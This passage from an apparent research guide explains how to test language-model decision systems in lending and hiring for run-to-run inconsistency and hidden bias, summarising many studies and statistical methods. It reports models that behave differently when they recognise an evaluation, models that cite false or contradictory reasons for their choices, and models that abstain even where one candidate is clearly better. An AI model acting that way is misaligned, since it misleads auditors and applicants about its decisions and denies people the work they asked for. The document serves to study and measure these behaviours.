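Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, applied the same idea to language models that are small by today's standards. They trained a detector of toxic posts 40 times on the same data, changing only the *random seed*, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as the published detector. On 34.2% of the test texts, at least two of the 35 disagreed. For a second detector, with 16 versions, the figure was 23.9%. The versions also disagreed on some texts that human annotators had labelled unanimously, so unclear texts can't fully explain the disagreement.

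Two versions of the detector picked at random disagreed on only 8.3% of texts, and where there was any conflict the typical split was 86 to 14. Gomez and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they compare the detector to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. The 34% counts every text on which at least one version differed, so it would also tend to rise with more versions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested newer models by varying the level of detail in the moderation instructions, and 95–96% of decisions stayed the same. That is encouraging, but changing the instructions is a different test from retraining the model.

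### Sending the same request again

A bank would probably rent a language model rather than train one, so its first concern is whether the model gives the same answer when it sees the same file twice. Developers can reduce randomness in a model's answers by setting its *temperature* to 0, which makes it pick the most likely next piece of text every time. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether models answer consistently at this setting. They wrote 500 questions based on American appeals that judges had decided two to one, and asked each question 20 times. Claude 3.5 contradicted itself at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

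The companies don't disclose enough to establish the cause, but one possible cause is that computers round numbers slightly differently when they do the same sums in a different order. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the model had weighed the same arguments differently. These models date from 2024 and the questions were deliberately hard, so the percentages are a poor guide to routine files or current systems, but they do show that a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee consistency.

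Other researchers have rerun models on decisions about people:

- *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) had chatbots rate résumés three times. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, most scored between 0.75 and 0.90, but two were poor.
- *Thought Branches* (2025) describes running interview decisions 100 times per prompt. Eight prompts gave mixed answers, averaging 46.3% in favour of an interview. The researchers picked these eight because they varied, so they show that near coin tosses occur, not how often.
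- Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, used real records from St Louis to rank homeless households by priority for help. They found the rankings "extremely inconsistent" from run to run, as well as between models and with the official scoring systems.
- *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared repeated gradings of 435 geometry exams. The total was identical in 67.5% of comparisons and within one point out of 40 in 77.2%. The paper calls this highly reliable, but in nearly a quarter of comparisons the student gained or lost more than a point, which could matter near a pass mark.

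Some newer systems return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, and they seem more consistent. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 items twice to five of these *decision models*. Four made the same choice both times on every item, and the fifth did so on 96% of items. With only 50 pairs, though, a model that changed none of its choices could still have a true rate of change of about 6%.

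In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the decision model Jev marked the same chemistry answers five times and changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of the items, all of which had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A bank using such a model could send files with probabilities in that range for a second look. A text-writing model in the same study gave consistent verdicts on 71 of 82 items.

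The number of runs limits what a tester can find. Let *p* again be a file's chance of approval.

| *p* | Chance that two runs agree | Chance that ten runs all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 90.5% | 60% |

Ten runs will usually reveal inconsistent decisions on a file near the borderline, but they will miss the inconsistency in most files that the model refuses one time in twenty. If the bank screens 100,000 such files, the model will refuse loans to about 5,000 applicants.

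### Rewording the request

An applicant could also describe the same facts in other words. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) extended predictive multiplicity from competing models to competing prompts. On a benchmark of medical questions, changing the prompt's format barely affected the models' overall accuracy, but it changed the answer to more than half of the questions. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed these changes.

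*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) is the closest study to the bank's problem. Priest took real complaints by American bank customers and had two language models rewrite each one in 36 styles, representing writers of different ages, places, education and social class, with instructions to keep every fact. Two language models and the decision model Jev then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money.

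Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-class styles did slightly better, but the rates of monetary awards never differed by more than 0.5 percentage points. However, two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6–6.3% of the time. That is a high rate given that the prompt told the models companies had historically paid in only 2.6% of cases. For Jev, Priest estimated that the writer's apparent identity accounted for only 1.6% of the variation between versions. Most of the rest came from incidental wording, the order of the options and noise.

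Some rewrites may have changed the facts. Two other language models checked a sample, and one flagged material changes in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%, but the inconsistency persisted among those that neither flagged.

### Does a chance decision wrong anyone?

Gomez and colleagues draw on the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who deny that an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs the person it affects. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", Creel and Hellman use it for procedures that serve the decision-maker's own goals badly, such as a poor screening tool used by a lender that wants profit. A rejected applicant could complain only if the lender owed it to applicants to pursue its own profit efficiently, which would be an odd duty. By the same reasoning, an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but wrongs nobody. Rejecting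 people for their race does wrong them, for reasons other than arbitrariness.

Creel and Hellman think scale changes this. Suppose a set of loan records includes only a few graduates of a certain college, all of whom happened to default, and a model trained on the records learns to refuse that college's graduates. They can borrow elsewhere if only one lender uses the model, but they lose access to credit if every lender uses it or a model trained on the same records. Exclusion on that scale harms a person enough to need a justification, and an accident in the data doesn't provide one. A criterion that raises lenders' profits provides some justification, though perhaps not enough. The systematic exclusion is therefore the wrong, and arbitrariness matters only because it leaves the lenders without a justification.

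An applicant with a 0.6 chance of approval who tries five lenders has about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of being refused by all five if the lenders decide independently, but a 40% chance if they all rely on one shared decision. On this view, a developer who eliminated run-to-run variation in a widely used model would remove a partial protection for applicants.

Using different models may not make lenders' decisions independent either. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's tests, any two of the three models agreed on 70–79% of answers, although each matched the actual court only about half the time. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models reached different verdicts on 39% of résumés, which would give some applicants a second chance.

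The objection that everyone is owed a reason applies more strongly to judges than to the employers and lenders Creel and Hellman discuss. Judges have a duty to decide by law, while employers and lenders may largely choose their own criteria. For Gomez and colleagues, a judge who flips coins violates procedural justice even when the result is legally correct. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge who lost his post for tossing a coin in a custody dispute. Creel and Hellman also argue that explanations are valuable for other reasons, because they help to expose forbidden grounds, correct errors in a file and show people what to improve.

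Their reply is persuasive for a lender that has announced no criteria. It is weaker for the imaginary bank if the bank has told applicants that it decides on ability to repay, because Creel and Hellman accept that announced criteria can create an obligation. If the model approves an applicant on six runs out of ten, the applicant's ability to repay is the same on all ten. Telling the applicant that their debts were too high does not explain the refusal, since the debts were just as high on the six runs that approved the loan. OpenAI's published instruction to apply the same standards across similar situations arguably creates a similar expectation.

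### Randomising on purpose

As a remedy, Creel and Hellman endorse a proposal by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues to keep several models of similar accuracy and pick one at random for each decision. If one model overlooks Alice, a good applicant, and another overlooks Juan, random selection gives both a chance with some employers, with little loss of accuracy.

This conflicts with the voting that Cooper and colleagues tested. If every bank used the same panel of models, any applicant whom most of the models voted against would be rejected everywhere. Abstaining avoids the conflict, provided that the people who take over the uncertain cases judge them independently and have time to do so. But abstentions can be frequent. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that a system that abstained whenever competing models conflict would abstain at a rate equal to its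 ambiguity, which was 44% for the COMPAS defendants.

A deliberate lottery is also easier to defend than a language model's accidental variation. The bank can restrict the lottery to applicants with nearly equal prospects, set the odds, record the draw and tell people about it. Accidental variation has none of these controls, and it gives an advantage to anyone who can submit the same file again. But choosing a model at random cannot remove a criterion that all the models share, so if every model in the pool marks down informal prose, informal writers gain nothing from the draw.

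### Consistent use of a bad criterion

These measures compare a model's decisions with each other, not with a standard for the correct decision, so they would not penalize a model that refuses every informal writer. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gives an example in which three language models picked out genes from experimental results. Their lists were nearly identical from run to run, but some shared no genes with the result of a standard statistical method.

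Ganesh and colleagues found that models tended to repeat the same wrong answers on a test of popular misconceptions, while their errors on the medical questions varied with the prompt, even though accuracy was similar on both benchmarks. Rerunning a test would expose only the medical errors. A changed decision may also correct one that was wrong, as *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) notes.

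Priest also tested a remedy in which a language model rewrote every complaint in one plain style before the decision. For GPT-4o-mini, this cut the gap between education levels by 94% and the gap between social classes by 87%. Decisions on individual complaints did not become more stable.

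## Experiments that change one detail at a time

A model may reach different decisions on the same file across runs, so a paired test has to show that decisions move in one direction more often than chance would explain.

### From job applications to language models

Economists developed this kind of test to study employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Some carried names common among white Americans and others names common among Black Americans. Employers called back the applicants with white-sounding names about 50% more often, a gap of roughly 3.2 percentage points, as recounted in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026).

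Language models are easier to test than employers, because a tester can submit both versions of an application in separate requests without arousing suspicion. Gao and colleagues wrote 24,024 pairs of applications, identical except for the applicant's name, for about 6,000 real American job advertisements. They then had fourteen models answer "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

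### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose the bank prepares two versions of each of 1,000 loan files. The applicant's paragraph is written formally in version A and informally in version B. The model makes the same decision on both versions of 910 files. It approves 60 files only in version A and 30 only in version B. Formal writing therefore raises the approval rate by (60 − 30)/1,000, or 3 percentage points.

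To check whether chance could explain this, the bank can use *McNemar's test*, which ignores the 910 pairs that agree. If writing style had no effect, each of the other 90 pairs would be as likely to favour one version as the other, so the bank would expect about 45 each way. With *b* and *c* as the two counts, the test statistic is:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 30² / 90 = 10

If style had no effect, a value this large would occur with a probability of about 0.0016. A less consistent model might show the same 3-point gap with 300 disagreements one way and 270 the other. The statistic would then be 30²/570, or about 1.6, and chance would produce a value at least that large about one time in five.

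Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.1 points. All 13 later models favoured the Black-sounding name, by up to 3.0 points. For seven of them, the gap was still significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The direction has clearly changed since GPT-3.5-turbo, but one model is weak evidence about its whole generation.

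McNemar's test detects a difference only when the pairs with different answers lean in one direction. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, about 12% of them, but these split 1,382 to 1,421, a negligible gap. The differences may come from ordinary variation between runs, or the model may react to particular names in ways that cancel out across each group. The researchers treated answers at temperature 0 as fixed, but models can vary even at that setting. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester has to submit some unchanged files twice and count how often the answers differ.

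Comparing the results with repeated answers to an identical prompt can change the conclusion. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini suggest jobs for male and female versions of the same résumés. The top five suggestions often differed between the two versions. In a small check on eight résumés, however, the lists for men and women overlapped as much as two answers to an identical prompt did, so the differences may not show that the model steers men and women towards different work.

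The baseline also has to match the comparison. Suppose a tester compares the gap between the best- and worst-treated of six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. Six random numbers usually spread more widely than two, so the groups will seem to differ more than the runs even if the model ignores group membership. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this mistake inflates the apparent gap by a factor of about 2.25.

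### Varying many details at once

A bank that suspects several details can test them together in a *factorial design*. It writes a file for every combination of details and estimates the weight of each detail from the whole set. Three details, such as formal writing, a northern postcode and low debts, give eight versions if each is either present or absent. The weight of formal writing is the average score of the four versions that have it minus the average of the four that don't. Postcode and debts balance out because each appears equally often in both groups.

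Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, used this design to study how Gemini 2.0 Flash matches freelance software developers with projects. They built 10,800 profiles and 16 project descriptions, based on a large European marketplace, and had the model score all 172,800 combinations three times on a ten-point scale. These were some of the weights, measured against a European man who fitted the project well:

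| Change to the profile | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project required | −2.25 |
| No track record on the marketplace | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female name | +0.002 (not significant) |
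| Arabic male name | +0.001 (not significant) |

The penalty for charging too little is the kind of unlisted criterion that an open-ended rule should cover. The model's explanations suggest that it treated a low rate as a sign of inexperience, even though the profile gave the developer's years of experience. A client looking for a bargain would not have wanted this penalty, and a test that varied only the names would not have revealed it.

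A factorial design can also reveal *interactions*, in which the effect of one detail depends on another. The Arabic name had almost no effect on average, but it lowered the score by 0.026 points when the rest of the profile matched the project. Inexperience lowered the score by 0.071 points less under an Arabic name, so an inexperienced developer scored about 0.045 points higher with an Arabic name. These effects are tiny and would matter only near a cut-off, but they show how a model can apply different standards to two groups and still give them the same average score.

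The number of versions doubles with every yes-or-no detail, so 20 details would require more than a million files. A tester can instead run a random sample of the combinations, though the results will be less precise. Many combinations will also be unlikely in real life. Including them helps to isolate the weight of each detail, but makes the results a poor guide to how often a problem occurs among real applicants.

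### A null result in hiring, lending and triage

One of the most careful recent tests found no clear demographic effect. It started from a puzzle about the form of the question. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on requests for aid and found that they favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some groups when ranking appeals side by side.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need urgent care). They chose 40 names, five for each combination of sex and race (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian). They then put every name on each of 12 nameless profiles per field, so no group had stronger profiles than another.

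The five models tested were Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four. These tasks and several side experiments took 40,726 requests in total.

The main analysis had 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in three fields and three formats. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance, so Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for the number of comparisons. After the correction, none were significant. The reversal they were looking for, between rating and ranking Black applicants for jobs, was 0.01 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.17).

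The ratings showed weak evidence of an effect. Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white ones on the five-point scale, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. That is about half the advantage Lukk found, and Vohra and Ravikiran concede that a reader could interpret it as a small but consistent preference.

How much to trust the null result depends on how small an effect the test could detect. As a check, gaps of known size were planted in the triage rankings, measured in units of roughly one place. The test estimated planted gaps of 0.50 and 0.25 as 0.48 and 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, with margins of error too wide to distinguish them from zero. The largest ranking gap in Lukk's study was 0.067 places, so the check does not show that the test could have detected an effect of that size.

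Stronger evidence comes from *equivalence tests*, which check whether a gap lies within a margin chosen in advance, rather than whether it differs from zero as an ordinary test does. Vohra and Ravikiran set the margins at the sizes of Lukk's effects. For hiring, they ruled out a ranking penalty of more than 0.052 places for Black applicants, but only after adding 12,000 ranked applications, which they decided to collect after seeing the first results. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so they could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's.

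They also reran Lukk's own aid appeals on their five models. Both effects appeared in the original direction, but neither was clearly different from zero. Something about the aid appeals may produce the reversal, but the data are too weak to establish that.

The largest measured effect came from list order. Being listed first was worth 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic gap. The difference between those two figures was uncertain, so list position mattered at least roughly as much as any demographic detail tested.

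In a side experiment with reworded instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran's schedule accidentally put Black names on weaker applications, which made Black applicants seem to lose 0.32 rating points. When they compared the same applications under different names, the gap fell to about 0.01.

### Placebos, ties and recognised tests

A *placebo attribute* is a harmless detail, such as a hobby, that a tester varies to see what result the test gives when no forbidden criterion is involved. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four copies of one application under names from four racial groups and allowed equal ranks. The models ranked all four copies equally every time, and Vohra and Ravikiran used placebos to interpret these ties.

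These ties show nothing specific about race, because the models also tied every set in which the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. They are therefore not evidence that the models ignored race, or that they hid a preference because the test was obvious. When the sets contained applications of different quality, which disguised the comparison, the models never tied all four. All the ranking results above come from those disguised sets.

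The models also identified the open tests as tests. In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier and had it choose the request's purpose from a list. The models labelled every open comparison by race a fairness test. When they described the purpose in their own words, they labelled 89% of these sets fairness or bias tests, the same share as for sets that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood.

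Given a list of purposes, the models called 70% of the disguised racial comparisons fairness tests, but they said the same of 74% of the disguised sets with no racial comparison, so the list itself evidently prompted that answer. When asked to answer in their own words, they identified only 2% of the disguised racial comparisons as fairness tests, which suggests that the disguise worked.

### Models that choose between equals

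Other researchers have found models much less willing to judge two candidates equal. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) generated résumés for real job advertisements by adding or removing particular qualifications, so they knew which candidate was better. They also made pairs with equal qualifications but different demographic signals, and let nine models choose a candidate or abstain.

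Given equally qualified software engineers, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained from choosing 99% of the time and GPT-5 98%, compared with 72% for GPT-4o-mini, 37% for Gemma 3 12B and 18% for Llama 3.1 8B. Models sometimes described the candidates as equal and then chose one, citing a false reason such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

The models generally abstained less often when a résumé stated the candidate's group outright, for example through an award from an association of Black professionals, than when only a name suggested it. With these explicit signals, the models chose white men over equally qualified candidates 14% of the time, and chose members of the other three groups (Black men, Black women and white women) about 24% of the time.

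Castleman and colleagues reworded one résumé in each equal pair, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran's open comparisons used identical text. Rewording makes the test more realistic, because two real applicants never submit the same résumé, but any single choice may then reflect the wording. Wording is a weaker explanation for the gap between groups, unless it happened to favour some of them.

A model that always abstained would pass the test on equal pairs but be useless for hiring. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96% of the equal pairs of software engineers, but it chose the better candidate in only 72% of the unequal pairs, mostly because it abstained there too.

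### A pay gap, and what causes it

Keita and colleagues had five models estimate job applicants' salaries from their résumés. They wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Each model made estimates in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Differences between racial groups varied much more from model to model.

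The male and female versions differed in more than the name. They also had different titles and pronouns, and different descriptions. In one example, the woman was an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the man was "technical" and a "technical lead". To separate these influences, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and combined each set of names, titles and pronouns with each set of descriptions. This is a small factorial design, and for the ordinary recruiter it gave these results:

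| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-typical description | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +3.7% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the apparent gender gap came from the descriptions. The other three models also responded to the name, title and pronouns, though only Llama clearly did so in the senior role. The descriptions raised the estimate for every model in both roles.

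A rule that forbids only sex discrimination would clearly cover the effect of the name. It is less clear whether it would cover the descriptions, since men and women can both call themselves people managers or technical leads. Anyone applying an open-ended rule would have to decide whether the difference between those phrases is a legitimate reason to pay someone more. Keita and colleagues accept that some of the descriptions could be professionally relevant.

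### Why the results differ

These studies appear to conflict partly because they varied different cues, and a model may respond to a strong cue but not a faint one. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the name, Castleman and colleagues added awards and memberships, and Keita and colleagues changed several details at once.

The *task* also matters. A salary estimate can show a 1% difference that would disappear in a yes-or-no decision or a rating from 1 to 5. Models may even favour different groups in different tasks. Keita and colleagues found a pay advantage for men, which they contrast with the preference for Black and female candidates that Karvonen and Marks found in interview decisions.

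Older and newer models behave differently too. Keita and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is now retired, and four other models well behind the current ones. Averaging across models can hide some of these differences. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black-sounding names by about one percentage point. If it did the same in Vohra and Ravikiran's study and the other four models showed no gap, the average would move by only 0.2 points, which is at the edge of the study's interval.

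The format of a task can change how much each detail affects a model's judgement. When Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini rank three freelancers instead of scoring them separately, names and education had more influence. Order effects can also differ in direction. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, showed four models a stronger and a weaker résumé side by side, and all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, by contrast, coming first was an advantage.

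Earlier tests also disagreed. Vohra and Ravikiran list Tamkin and colleagues' 2023 study among early tests that found favouritism towards women and minorities, while others that similarly changed one detail at a time found penalties for minority applicants.

### The limits for an open list

A paired test can examine only a detail that somebody has thought to change. Even with 172,800 combinations, Hoffmann and colleagues could find the penalty for low rates only because they had included daily rates among their variables. A tester can have a language model propose more details to change, but must still run a separate comparison for each one.

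A name also signals several things at once, including income, education and citizenship. Similarly, "Mrs" reveals marital status as well as gender, and replacing "Ms" with "Mrs" changed GPT-3.5's pay gap by about $570 for the ordinary recruiter. A separate objection is that nobody can change a person's race while leaving everything else about them the same. A model may also fail to recognise the intended group. In a check by Keita and colleagues, four models almost always identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended, but only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the white ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

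Under a closed list, a tester who finds that names affect the model's decisions still has to show that it responded to race and not to social class. That distinction is less pressing under an open list, because a lender would struggle to justify either reason. But a null result is harder to interpret under both kinds of list, since a name may carry two signals that push the decision in opposite directions.

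Models may behave differently when they notice a test. Lukk found bias several times larger in disguised tests than in open ones. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a more direct experiment, on whether models' own values influence their answers. Adding a sentence to each prompt to say it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias for almost all models.

Models don't always behave differently when they recognise a test, however. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work finding that only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%, and other work finding that models' stated awareness of a test had little effect on what they did. Recognition is also hard to measure. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts chosen because they revealed recognition well in one model could do no better than chance in another. The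 evidence makes an open fairness test a poor basis for clearing a model, but it doesn't show that every model that passes is hiding something.

A pass also applies only to the format tested. If the bank tests its model by having it rate single files and then uses it to rank 50 applicants for ten loans, the test has not covered the effect of list order. A new prompt or model version would also require another test.

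### How to make a null result informative

The bank should decide how large an effect would matter before it runs the test. Suppose 1,000 pairs produce 90 disagreements, 45 in each direction. The measured gap is zero, but the 95% interval runs from about −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points. Among 100,000 applicants, 1.9 points is 1,900 loans. At the same rate of disagreement, the bank would need about 7,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of one point.

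A larger sample helps only with chance. Other explanations for a null result need their own checks:

| Why the test might find nothing | What the bank can add |
|---|---|
| The model hardly distinguishes between any files | A relevant change, such as doubling the applicant's debts |
| The test cannot detect a real bias | A planted criterion, such as an instruction to favour chess players slightly |
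| The model ties any files that look the same | A placebo attribute, and files of different quality |
| The model recognises the test | Disguised comparisons, and an open question about the request's purpose |
| The bias appears only in real use | The actual prompt and format, with the order of files rotated |
| Opposite effects cancel out | A factorial design that estimates interactions |

Planting the criterion in the model's instructions is better than planting it in its recorded decisions. Adding a gap to finished rankings tests whether the statistical analysis can detect it, but an instruction also tests whether the files and the format let a biased model act on its bias. The bank should plant a weak preference as well as a strong one, since a test that catches only blatant favouritism offers little reassurance about subtle cases.

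The bank should also examine the individual pairs with the largest differences. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes in India. Yet GPT-OSS-120B scored one version of a résumé 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Among thousands of scores, some large gaps will arise by chance, so the bank should rerun such a pair many times before deciding whether the name made the difference.

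## Automated searches for unlisted criteria

A paired test can show that a detail changes a model's decisions, but somebody has to choose the detail. The bank's staff might suspect that postcodes and formal prose affect decisions but never think to check whether mentioning a holiday does. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) notes that much of the research on bias in language models has focused on explicit, easily identified forms such as stereotyping and derogatory language. Some researchers now have language models propose the criteria and write the test files.

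### From 30 files to a list of candidates

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a search for unstated factors that starts without a list. They count a criterion as unstated if it changes a model's decisions and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. The search has six steps:

1. A program sorts the files into ten groups with similar text and picks three files from each.
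2. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 files, without seeing any decisions, and lists features that might sway a decision. For each feature it writes one instruction for adding it to a file and another for removing it.
3. A cheaper model follows both instructions on many files, producing pairs such as a formal and a casual version of the same loan application.
4. Another model rates up to 100 pairs per criterion on whether anything else of importance changed. The criterion survives if at least 75% of its pairs are clean.
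5. The model under test decides on the original files. If it cites a criterion in more than 30% of its answers, the search drops that criterion.
6. The model decides on the paired files, starting with about 200 and roughly doubling the number at each stage. After each stage, the program applies McNemar's test, checks again for citations, and drops criteria with almost no chance of reaching significance.

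The check for unwanted changes removed 235 of 556 criteria, including 65% of those for hiring. For example, when the model lengthened a résumé, it also added achievements, and when it replaced Harvard with a community college, it also turned a bachelor's degree into a lower qualification. Discarding such pairs keeps these changes from distorting the results but leaves some criteria untested. Age was one of them, because the "older" résumés also showed more experience. Many laws list age, so a bank would have to test it some other way.

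### Preferences in hiring, loans and admissions

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models screened 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The search produced 52 findings, with effects that ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4.

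| Favoured feature | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 points | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Minority religion | None | 1 model, 3.7 | None |
| Good English | None | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | None |
| Formal tone | None | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | None |
| Spanish ability | 1 model, 4.0 | None | None |

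The imaginary bank's preference for formal prose therefore also occurs in real models. Gemma 3 27B approved formal applications 4.4 points more often than casual ones and cited the style in only 2.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, an applicant with a good credit score wanted $73,937 for a holiday. The model approved the formal version but called the purpose "a significant red flag" in the casual one. However, only the formal version said that the applicant's family would come along, so this pair does not test style alone.

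In another pair of applications, Claude Sonnet 4 used the same fact to justify opposite decisions. The applicant was a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model found the income suspiciously high for his job and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan. Each explanation sounds plausible by itself, so someone who read only the refusal would have little reason to suspect that race had played a part.

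All but six of the 52 findings concern sex, race, ethnicity or religion. The total also counts different versions of the same criterion separately. The hiring findings, for instance, include six ways of signalling sex, such as changing a first name or a pronoun. The search found three criteria that nobody had listed: English proficiency, formal tone and Spanish ability.

In all the findings on sex and race, the models favoured women and minorities, as did most of the later models in Gao and colleagues' test of job applicants' names. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for older biases, but they have no direct evidence for this. All seven models date from 2025, so current models may have different preferences.

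A third of the findings have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which seems to contradict their statistical significance. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method for two independent groups. That method ignores the pairing that makes McNemar's test sensitive, so the intervals are wider than they need to be.

### Criteria that the models cite openly

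The final list excluded the largest effects because the models cited them. Living near the job raised a candidate's chances by 20 points in one test, and a stated willingness to learn raised them by 18. Good English raised them by 21.5 points in hiring, and the model cited it in 79% of its responses. In lending, good English had a much smaller effect, and models rarely mentioned it.

Dropping cited criteria makes sense for Arcuschin and colleagues, who wanted to know what a reader of the stated reasoning would miss. It makes less sense for a bank with an open-ended rule, since a model that refuses people for their religion breaks the rule whether or not it states that reason.

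The problem is clearest in Grok 4.1 Fast, which had no unstated factors in admissions mainly because it mentioned so much. In one answer it inferred from the name Shanice that the applicant probably belonged to an underrepresented minority and wrote that this "adds diversity value", though it had not been instructed to consider diversity. In loan decisions it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, and the citation checker could wrongly count such a remark as a reason.

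The search also excludes from the paired tests any criterion that a model often cites in its ordinary answers. In admissions, this removed 62 to 69 of the 79 candidate criteria, depending on the model. A bank that adopts the search should therefore test the cited criteria too and list the results separately. Many of these criteria, such as debts, will be legitimate, but someone has to check which ones are.

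### The price of testing many criteria

The more criteria a tester checks, the more often chance will produce an apparent effect. Suppose the bank tests 50 criteria at the usual threshold of 0.05 and none has any effect. It should expect two or three false alarms, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or 92%.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of criteria. With 50 criteria, the probability for each must be no higher than 0.05/50 = 0.001. The bank's earlier result, in which formal writing gained 60 approvals and lost 30 in 1,000 pairs, had a probability of about 0.0016. This would be convincing if the bank had tested only formal writing, but it is too high for a search through 50 criteria.

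With 2,500 pairs and the same rates, the counts would be 150 and 75:

χ² = (150 − 75)² / (150 + 75) = 25

The probability is now below 0.000001, so formal writing passes easily. At these rates, the bank needs about 1,080 pairs per criterion to reach the threshold when it tests 50 criteria, and about 1,950 when it tests 5,000. The number of pairs per criterion less than doubles, but the total grows about 180-fold because there are 100 times as many criteria.

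Checking the results after every stage creates a similar problem, because chance gets several opportunities to produce a striking result. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore demand much stronger evidence early on. If *t* is the share of the files used so far, the threshold is:

2 × (1 − Φ(*z* / √*t*))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *z* is the value that matches the final threshold, which is 3.29 for a threshold of 0.001. Halfway through the files, the threshold is about 0.000003. A count of 75 against 38 at that point has a probability of about 0.0005, which is above the threshold, so the search would continue. Stopping early for clear successes and hopeless cases saved about a third of the total cost.

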